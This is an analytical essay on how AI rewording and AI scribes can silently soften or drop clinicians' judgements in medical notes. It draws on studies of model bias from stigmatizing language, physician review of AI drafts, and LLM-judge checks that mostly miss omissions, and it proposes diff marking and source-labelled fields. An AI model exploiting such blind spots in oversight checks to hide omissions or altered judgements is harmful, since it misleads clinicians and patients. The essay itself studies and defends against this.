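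The argument also depends on readers discounting a judgement when they can see it. The experiment on Mr. R gives some reason to doubt that they do. Many readers of the harsh note recognised its hostility, yet as a group they still had worse attitudes toward him. If readers don't discount open hostility much, hiding it in neutral wording removes little protection.

A supervisor can also object to "demanding", and a patient can ask for a correction, but both are harder when the judgement sounds like a clinical finding. Professionals can make a judgement sound that way without a model's help. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation* describes a patient whose suicide attempt became "impulsive" in an emergency department's assessment, although she disagreed. According to the study, such changes are likely to go uncontested in medical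 files and may affect how later clinicians see the patient's risk.

Clinicians may also need training to notice this kind of wording. *Beyond Words* suggests having medical students compare a patient "with 10/10 pain" to one "stating he has 10/10 pain", because such language can at first seem neutral to them.

There are better reasons to think that a judgement can keep its influence after rewording than to think that readers trust the reworded version more. A direct test would randomly give clinicians a harsh note, a neutral rewording with the same facts, or a note with a fairer selection of facts, and compare their decisions. Nobody seems to have done this with clinicians, but one similar experiment used language models as the readers.

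### Nine models and four invented patients

Huang and colleagues used pairs of harsh and neutral sentences to test the treatment decisions of nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The two sentences in a pair often differed in their facts. The invented patients had sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) or fibromyalgia (a condition that causes widespread pain). Each patient had a neutral note, in which the researchers could replace up to 21 sentences or phrases with stigmatizing ones, of which seven expressed doubt, seven blame and seven contempt.

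Each note had 15 versions. One was neutral, nine contained one, four or seven stigmatizing sentences of a single kind, and five contained one, four, seven, 14 or 21 stigmatizing sentences of mixed kinds. The researchers also varied personal details such as name, age and gender in 128 ways, which gave 15 × 128 = 1,920 queries for each model and condition.

The model had to choose one of four treatment options. The least intensive scored 0, the two intermediate options scored 50 each, and the most intensive scored 100. For the patient with knee pain, continuing the current plan scored 0, ordering an MRI scan or referring him to a surgeon scored 50, and doing both scored 100. The researchers measured the effect of the wording as a difference in average scores:

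effect = average score with stigmatizing language − average score with the neutral note

For example, if a model chose both the scan and the surgeon for all 128 variants of the neutral note, but chose only the scan for half the variants of a harsh note, the effect would be −25.

All nine models tended to recommend less care after reading stigmatizing language. A single sentence of it shifted their decisions, and more shifted them further. Doubt had the largest effect of the three kinds of stigmatizing language. The wording affected their decisions far more than the patients' race, gender or other personal details.

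Decisions shifted most for fibromyalgia and least for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no objective test can confirm fibromyalgia, so a model has little evidence to weigh against the writer's doubt. The same would apply to many complaints of pain.

The models also completed a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions such as how much they liked the patient. Their answers became more negative for every condition. Asking a language model whether it likes someone is odd, but the answers might indicate the tone it would use in a letter to that patient.

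The treatment scores call for some caution because they measure how much care a model recommended, not whether that care was right, and a scan or a higher opioid dose isn't always better. The 128 variants of each note were also nearly identical, so the experiment shows how consistently the models reacted to four stories but is much weaker evidence of how they would react to other notes. Finally, the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or reduced it as far as the settings allowed.

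Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies, but only on the most affected model for each condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. One remedy was to let the model reason at length before choosing a treatment. The other was to have it rewrite the note neutrally, then choose a treatment based on the rewrite. For the rewrite, the researchers told it to remove blame, doubt and disparagement, keep every clinically relevant fact, and add nothing.

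Rewriting reduced the bias less than extended reasoning did, and neither eliminated it. Extended reasoning also helped much less when a note contained many stigmatizing sentences. The researchers chart the difference between the two methods but don't give its size in the text. The other five models might have done better at rewriting, since a model easily swayed by loaded wording may also be a poor judge of which words to change.

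### Why rewriting helped so little

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise stigmatizing language even though it influences them. This is plausible because ChatGPT-4o found only about half of such language in the maternity notes. If this explanation is right, the rewriting failed to remove words like "insists".

The other possibility is that the models did remove the loaded words, but the judgement survived in the facts. In the neutral note about the man with sickle cell disease, he had recently moved and had to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. Because of this, he had trouble getting to an appointment and couldn't collect his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug that reduces pain crises. The harsh note also mentions the three blocks, but doesn't connect them to the appointment or the drug. It says he "no-showed" and was "poorly compliant". It also says he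 swore at a nurse, which the neutral note doesn't mention.

A flawless rewrite of the harsh note could record that he missed the appointment and hasn't taken the drug regularly, but not that the distance was the reason, because the instructions ruled out adding anything. The note about the man with knee pain has the same problem. In the neutral version, he didn't have time for an exercise class, but in the harsh one he just didn't turn up.

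If this second explanation is right, the experiment is a clear example of laundering, with a language model as the reader. The rewritten note would contain nothing a reviewer would object to, but the patient would still get less care.

The strong effect of doubt suggests that differences in the facts don't explain all of the bias. Many of the doubting sentences changed little except the wording, as when "His symptoms have not improved" became "He claims that his symptoms have not improved". But ChatGPT found doubt markers more easily than most other kinds of stigmatizing language in the maternity notes. If the models in this experiment found them as easily, they would have removed many of them, and more of the remaining bias would have come from the facts.

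Both explanations are probably partly right. Huang and colleagues have published their models' raw outputs, and reading the rewritten notes would largely settle how much each explanation contributes. A clinician could also rewrite the harsh notes under the same rules. If the models still recommended less care, the facts in the notes would be the more likely cause.

### What loaded words are evidence of

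Cleaning up a note can also destroy evidence. In the constructed note, "claims" shows that the doctor suspected a blow to the head. If nobody ordered a scan and the woman turned out to have bleeding in her brain, her daughter could use that word as evidence that the doctor had recognised the risk. If a model had changed it to "reports", the doctor would seem to have had no reason for concern.

In other cases, a doubt marker is evidence that a doctor didn't believe a patient's account of their symptoms. If the disbelief comes from prejudice, it is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* traces this prejudice to a negative stereotype. The disbelief wrongs the patient as someone who has knowledge to offer, and the doctor may also miss something true.

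Fricker's strict definition requires that the loss of credibility result from the listener's prejudice about the speaker's identity. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, argue that research on healthcare often fails to show that prejudice was the cause. A doctor may have disregarded a remark because it was medically irrelevant. *A reply to “Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare”* agrees that doctors often disregard remarks for this reason, and repeats one doctor's example of a patient saying "when I eat lettuce my elbow hurts".

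A single use of the word "claims" therefore can't prove testimonial injustice. But if doctors use such words more often about one group of patients across thousands of notes, prejudice becomes a more likely explanation. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) list the three kinds of doubt marker on which they based their earlier finding about Black patients' notes: words of doubt, quotations from the patient, and phrasing that presents the patient's account as hearsay.

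*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 15 million notes from a single year for stigmatizing terms. Only 0.6% of the notes contained one, but 15.9% of patients who had experienced homelessness had at least one such note, compared with 3.1% of all patients.

A rewriting tool would make this kind of research much harder. Suppose doubt markers appear in 12% of notes about one group and 8% of notes about another, and a tool removes nine out of ten from both. The rates fall to 1.2% and 0.8%. The first is still one and a half times the second, but a researcher would need about 11 times as many notes to detect the difference reliably. If the tool removed every marker, the records would look fair even if doctors still believed one group less.

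A judgement that survives in neutral wording matters more if stigmatizing language is mainly a sign of poor care than if it is a cause. *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2025) treats such language as a marker of bias. Among 18,897 patients who gave birth, those with stigmatizing language in their notes had 68% higher odds of heavy bleeding afterwards. Long, difficult labours could explain part of this link, because they increase the risk of bleeding and give staff more occasion to write "poor effort with pushing". But if the wording does reflect worse care, changing it would remove the warning sign without improving the care.

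However, the wording of a record was never complete evidence of prejudice. *Medical misogyny* points out that testimonial injustice can happen before anyone speaks, when a prejudiced listener doesn't ask. A doctor who assumes that a patient will exaggerate may never ask how bad the pain is, and the note will then contain no marker of doubt for a researcher to count or a model to remove.

Patients also have a more direct interest in the original words. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* treats withholding notes from patients as an epistemic injustice in itself. A patient who can read a cleaned-up note is better off than one who can't see her notes at all, but she still may not find out that the doctor didn't believe her.

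### How archivists correct offensive descriptions

Archivists have faced a similar problem with catalogues that describe people in racist or otherwise offensive terms. A leaflet from MARAC (2024), an American association of archivists, stresses the harm of leaving these descriptions unchanged, though some critics regard rewriting them as censorship. The leaflet describes offensive and obfuscating language as abundant in archives, and cites the archivist Bergis Jules, who called the result a "failure of care". Since language can obfuscate without being offensive, a description can need correcting even if it sounds polite.

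Several archives keep the old description when they correct it. Western Libraries promises in *Problematic Language in Archival Description* to preserve earlier descriptions for context and research. Harvard Library's *Examples of documenting inclusive and reparative work* contains a note on the papers of Pauli Murray. The note names the archivist who revised the description in November 2022, lists what she added, and includes instructions for getting the previous version.

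University of Toronto Libraries has different rules for words written by an archivist and words written by the material's creator. Under *When an archivist has described a record using an offensive term*, archivists correct the language, log who made the change and when, and store the original description. Under *When a record title includes an offensive term supplied by the creator*, they may replace a slur in the catalogue's version of the title, but the original title stays on the item.

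Archivists readily correct the labels on documents, but they don't rewrite the documents. By this standard, a model that summarises a chart is doing something like an archivist's job, because the documents it describes still exist. A model that replaces a doctor's note with a reworded version is changing the document itself.

The comparison has limits, because the people described in old archives are often dead, and clinicians don't use catalogue entries to choose pain relief. A medical note can affect its subject's treatment within minutes, so there is a stronger case for changing what its readers see.

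### The reply that patients come first

That difference supports the best reply to worries about lost evidence. Lindsey Ulin, the palliative care physician who wrote about stigmatizing notes for Doximity, urges colleagues to delete stigmatizing phrases from templates and copied notes now, without waiting for better AI. Ulin also thinks AI can help clinicians find and correct such language. On this view, protecting patients who may get worse care because of a label matters more than preserving the label for researchers who might later want to count it.

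The reply is convincing for plain insults. Nobody should have to leave "difficult and demanding" where the night nurse will read it just so that researchers can study it later. A hospital can also protect the patient without losing the evidence by keeping the original out of everyday view.

But the reply assumes that rewording protects the patient, and the experiment with language models suggests it may not protect them much. Ulin cites a study in which 14 models answered clinical questions, and 35% of the answers contained stigmatizing language. The figure fell to 6% when the instructions listed terms to avoid. The vocabulary improved greatly, but this doesn't show whether the answers conveyed the same judgements in words that weren't on the list.

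Some of the evidence is useful to patients now, as well as to future researchers. A man whose doctor didn't believe he was in pain last week may want to complain this week, and he'll have a weaker case if a language model has already changed "insists" to "reports" in his record.

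## Why the changes go unnoticed and how records can show them

A changed judgement is silent if the professional who signs the record doesn't notice it, later readers can't see it, and automatic checks don't flag it. In the constructed note about the 74-year-old woman who fell, the change from "Claims she did not hit her head" to "Reports that she did not hit her head" could easily be silent. The doctor skims a draft that sounds right, the night team sees only the final text, and the software finds no false statement, because the patient did report it.

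### What the person who signs notices

Hospitals that use AI scribes rely on clinicians to correct the drafts before signing them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians who tried a scribe at the University of California, Davis. In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

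Light editing may mean that the drafts were good. When the physicians rated 356 drafts for errors, they had no concerns about 68% of them. But they found omissions in 18%, more than any other kind of error. One draft left out a discussion of home safety and a recommendation of assisted living, an omission similar to the loss of "Not safe to go home alone" from the constructed note. The survey asked the physicians specifically about omissions, but a doctor signing notes between patients has no such prompt.

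Clinicians fill some gaps in AI notes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added 18,140 words to 248 notes and deleted 2,274, and they deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. A doctor who remembers the consultation can supply a missing fact, but to correct a distorted judgement, the doctor must notice that a fluent sentence is slightly wrong. Of the edits that Guo and colleagues examined at Irvine, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures and orders, and only 4.1% changed how certain a statement was.

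Planting errors in AI drafts tests more directly whether professionals notice them. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design). Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with it properly, and they sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to epocrates. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited 34 of 144 AI-drafted answers to patients, and one said they left an answer unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

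Checking still helps greatly with some errors. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in healthcare, cites a finding that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page, but the paper warns that omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing.

A model's style may be harder still to notice. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people write two personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, alone and edit AI drafts of four others until they sounded like their own writing. On an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards the participants' own writing but left them closer to the model's. Different people's edited drafts also resembled each other more than their unassisted texts did. The participants didn't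 seem to notice, since they rated the edited drafts as no less typical of their style than the texts they had written alone.

The measure may have picked up features the participants didn't care about. It also compared texts on different subjects, which could make the edited drafts look less like the participants' own writing than they were. The study still suggests that "this sounds like me" is a poor test of how much a model has contributed, but it doesn't show that writers miss changes in meaning, because a person can express a judgement accurately in someone else's style. A doctor tidying a note also usually isn't trying to restore their own style, as these participants were.

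### What later readers can see

A later reader normally has only the signed version, so they will assume that the doctor chose the word "reports".

Sometimes the context reveals a change. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which two of three commercial scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The tools had turned the patient's account into examination findings. An alert reader could spot this because nobody can examine an abdomen by phone. After an in-person visit, the same error would look like an ordinary finding.

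Errors can also spread to other documents. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a US National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee warned that the next AI summary may treat an error in a note as confirmed history. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described deciding to stop a patient's tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects. The scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If that had stayed in the record, a colleague would have read it as Yazdany's own decision.

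### What automatic checks miss

Companies also check notes with a second language model, an LLM judge, which compares the note with the transcript and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges, including one of their own that they use commercially, can detect omissions. They built pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one.

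Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note the lower score, with ties counting as half:

D = (pairs with the flawed note scored lower + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A judge that guessed would have a D of 0.5. One design gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its D was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585.

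Across eight designs, D was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the designs checked only whether the transcript supported what was in the note, so they could be expected to miss omissions. The other four also checked whether anything important was missing, but did little better, at 0.54 to 0.63.

Checking is harder for a hospital because it has only one note, not a pair to compare. Among the designs that produced a score and kept false alarms below 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

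Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for judges to detect because, unlike false statements, they leave nothing to check. They ran the eight designs without step-by-step reasoning, to match the budgets of real deployments. Allowing one design to reason raised its D for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, and a judge from Google's Gemini family also did better on single notes. Both judges were still much better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions.

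Asking many specific questions worked better than asking the general one. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, leaving about 38 per consultation. A model then checks whether the note includes each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told a model to list the facts and then check them caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Unlike the pipeline, it didn't identify the missing fact.

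The pipeline caught 20.6% of omissions under the rule about critical facts, but only 7.6% when the researchers averaged the same results into one score with equally few false alarms. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the average.

Even the better methods missed most omissions, and the thresholds didn't transfer to real notes. On notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those in which a panel had confirmed no problem. At that rate, a doctor who wrote 20 sound notes in a day would get four or five unnecessary warnings. The pipeline never flagged a note that restated the missing fact elsewhere, though such notes also lose the least information. It was worse than the ordinary judges at detecting additions and alterations,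 so a hospital would need both.

These tests concerned facts from conversations. A similar test for a reworded note would list the judgements in the original, with their strength and source, and check each one against the new version. The list would have to include "the doctor doubts that she did not hit her head", which a model might leave out if it classed the doubt as bias. Someone would also have to specify which judgements matter. Two leading models hardly agreed on how important each missing detail was when they had no written criteria (a kappa of 0.18), while a different pair with criteria reached 0.66.

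### A privacy tool that removed medical facts

De-identification removes names, addresses and other identifying details from records so that researchers can use them. It should leave the medical content unchanged, which makes it a useful test of whether standard measures detect unintended losses. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several de-identification tools on referral letters from Alberta and discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. A physician and a computer scientist then reviewed samples of 500 wrongly removed items for each tool they examined.

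Llama 3.3, the language model in the study, lost clinically relevant information in 89 of the 500 wrong removals from the letters and 252 of the 500 from the discharge summaries. Physicians rated most of these losses as high-impact (67 and 195 respectively). An older tool, Deidentify, did worse on the discharge summaries, losing clinically relevant information in 444 of its 500 removals.

One existing measure of lost clinical information uses a program to predict diagnosis codes from the original note and from the edited one, then calculates the overlap between the two sets (the Jaccard index). Deleting "Not safe to go home alone" would probably leave every code unchanged, so the edited note would get a perfect score. Aghakasiri and colleagues point out that family circumstances and employment can also affect treatment without affecting a diagnosis code.

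They compared this measure with annotators' sentence-by-sentence checks of 20 notes. A good measure would correlate strongly with the share of sentences that had kept their clinical meaning, but the correlation was −0.34 for the letters and 0.04 for the discharge summaries. The researchers' own method matches up the original and edited sentences and asks a model whether any clinical meaning changed. Its correlations were 0.78 and 0.40. The test was small, and 0.40 is not strong. The method also needs the original text, so a hospital that discards its originals can't use it.

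### Narrower requests and marked changes

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to change less, but instructions to preserve voice or make minimal edits only partly worked in the studies of stories and student essays. An instruction also only partly helped one of Fox and colleagues' judges. Telling it to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6% with no more false alarms, but it still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

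Limiting what the model can edit is safer. A doctor could select "Difficult and demanding with staff, as always" and ask for a factual replacement, and the software could insert only the replacement into the note. The model then couldn't change the discharge assessment. It would still lack the facts about what the woman had done, so the best response would be to ask the doctor.

For longer rewrites, the software can mark the changes without using a language model. Guo and colleagues used a standard algorithm that compares two texts word by word and identifies insertions, deletions and replacements. They then displayed each AI draft beside the final note, with the differences in colour. This kind of comparison would always show a change from "Claims" to "Reports".

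Some evidence suggests that marking deletions makes them easier to notice, at least for language models. Fox and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models given both versions of a text were good at finding insertions but did far worse on omissions. Placing a marker wherever text had disappeared recovered much of the loss. A judge checking a scribe's note can't add these markers because it doesn't have the locations of the gaps, but software that compares a reworded note with its original can.

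Marks are less useful when a model has rewritten every sentence, because nearly all the text is coloured. A plain comparison also marks a change from "Blood pressure" to "BP" as prominently as the removal of an expression of doubt. A more useful display would highlight changes to hedges, reporting verbs, professional assessments and named sources, and the doctor would be asked to accept or reject each one. Finding those changes would again depend on a word list or a model, so the full comparison should remain available.

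### Keeping the original or the transcript

If a professional wrote the note before a model reworded it, the original is the best evidence of what they meant. The hospital can keep it as an earlier version and record who requested the rewrite and which model was used. Anyone who later wonders about "Longstanding pattern of challenging interactions with staff" can then see that the professional wrote "Difficult and demanding".

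An ambient scribe's draft has no earlier written version, so the nearest equivalent is a transcript. Kaiser Permanente's *Quality assurance informs large scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation* describes a system that gives the physician a transcript along with the draft. Comparing the two can show whether the doctor said "possibly" where the tool wrote a definite diagnosis.

A transcript can't account for everything in the signed note. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 encounters documented with an AI scribe from Abridge, where they work or have worked. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added something that the model's input didn't support. The addition might be a new test result, a conversation with a colleague or a doubt that nobody voiced in front of the patient. To trace a judgement, a hospital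 would therefore need the transcript, the AI draft and the clinician's edits.

### Quotations and named sources

Copying a judgement word for word prevents a model from weakening it. A rule that models copy professional assessments verbatim would have kept "No suicidality" intact in the German psychiatric notes. The rule would also preserve a careless assessment, but the doctor could then correct it knowingly.

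Quoting patients is less straightforward. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a scribe turned a plain question about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". The researchers considered this accurate, but the original exchange would tell a later psychiatrist exactly what the patient had been asked. In ordinary notes, however, quotation marks around a few of the patient's words can signal disbelief. A separate field for the patient's own words would largely avoid this problem, because everything in it would be a quotation.

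Many medical notes already have separate sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. These don't prevent a doctor from writing "claims" in the patient's account, which puts the doctor's doubt in a section that is supposed to belong to the patient. Labelling each statement with its source would separate the two. The constructed note might then look like this:

| Field | Entry | Source |
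|---|---|---|
| Patient's account | Did not hit her head | Patient |
| Family's account | Found her on the kitchen floor | Daughter |
| Family's opinion | Has stopped looking after herself | Daughter |
| Findings | Blood pressure 148/84 lying, 119/76 standing | Person who measured it |
| Assessment | Fall likely due to the drop in blood pressure | Admitting doctor |
| Assessment | May have hit her head. Reason: *to be completed* | Admitting doctor |
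| Assessment | Not safe to go home alone. Reason: *to be completed* | Admitting doctor |
| Query before signing | "Difficult and demanding with staff, as always": what happened? | Admitting doctor |

"Second fall this month" has no row, because the note doesn't show whether it came from the patient, the daughter or an earlier record. The doctor would have to add the source.

The record now states the doubt about the head injury and who holds it. If the doctor saw a bruise, it goes in the "Reason" box and the next team can decide about a scan. If the doctor had no reason beyond disliking the patient, the empty box makes the lack of a reason harder to ignore. A model could help sort the sentences, but it shouldn't fill in the reasons, since it has no access to them. The query about the patient's behaviour should either be replaced with a fact ("rang the bell nine times in an hour") or be removed.

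This layout is an illustration that nobody has tested on a ward. Busy doctors may fill the boxes with stock phrases, and separate fields can break up reasoning that depends on "because" or "although". Yazdany, who spoke at the same workshop as Lee, doesn't use the scribe's assessment section, because writing it is part of thinking through the case. A simpler version of the same remedy would be to let the model draft the accounts and findings while the professional writes the assessment. Some clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues already limit the tool to the sections they find more reliable.

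### What the law requires

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, gives patients the right to request amendments to their records. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if the record is accurate and complete. If it agrees, it must identify the affected entries and attach or link the amendment, but the rule doesn't require it to erase the old text. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the hospital must attach or link to the disputed entry.

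The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments, but the right doesn't let a patient replace a doctor's opinion with their own.

Britain kept the same right when it left the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, says in its guidance that it may be difficult to call a recorded opinion inaccurate if the record clearly shows that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. The regulator also says that when a diagnosis turns out to be wrong, the record should probably contain both the original diagnosis and the final findings, because the patient did receive the first one.

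Under this approach, laundering can make a record easier to challenge. "The admitting doctor found her demanding" is an accurate record of an opinion, even if the opinion was unfair. "Longstanding pattern of challenging interactions with staff" reads as a statement of fact, so the patient could argue that it is misleading.

However, the rights to amendment and correction depend on somebody making a request. A patient who reads "Reports that she did not hit her head" has no reason to ask whether the note once said "Claims". The GDPR also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate without waiting for a complaint, but no specific rule in it requires a hospital to mark the words a model changed before a doctor signed the note.

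### Time, privacy and preserved insults

Checking takes time that AI tools are supposed to save. The emergency department study estimated that reading its 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. Reading an original of similar length alongside each one would roughly double that. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Checking would be quicker if reviewers saw only the changed judgements, and it makes sense to spend the most time on those that affect safety, such as suicide risk and discharge.

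Stored audio is a greater privacy risk than a stored note because it includes everything people said, relevant or not. At UC Davis, the scribe listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, so it had processed health information about someone who wasn't the patient. The GDPR prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Deleting recordings quickly protects people from leaks, but a court may later need the recordings. A transcript without the audio is less intrusive, but it can contain the tool's mistakes.

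If the hospital keeps original versions, it also keeps any insults in them. To keep these out of everyday view, it could store the originals in a version history, log everyone who views them, and require staff to give a reason for viewing them. The hospital shouldn't promise doctors that patients will never see the originals, because in Europe the right of access to personal data generally extends to stored earlier versions.

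Doctors who know that their first wording will be kept may write fewer insults, but they may also leave out tentative judgements, as some clinicians did when patients gained access to their notes.
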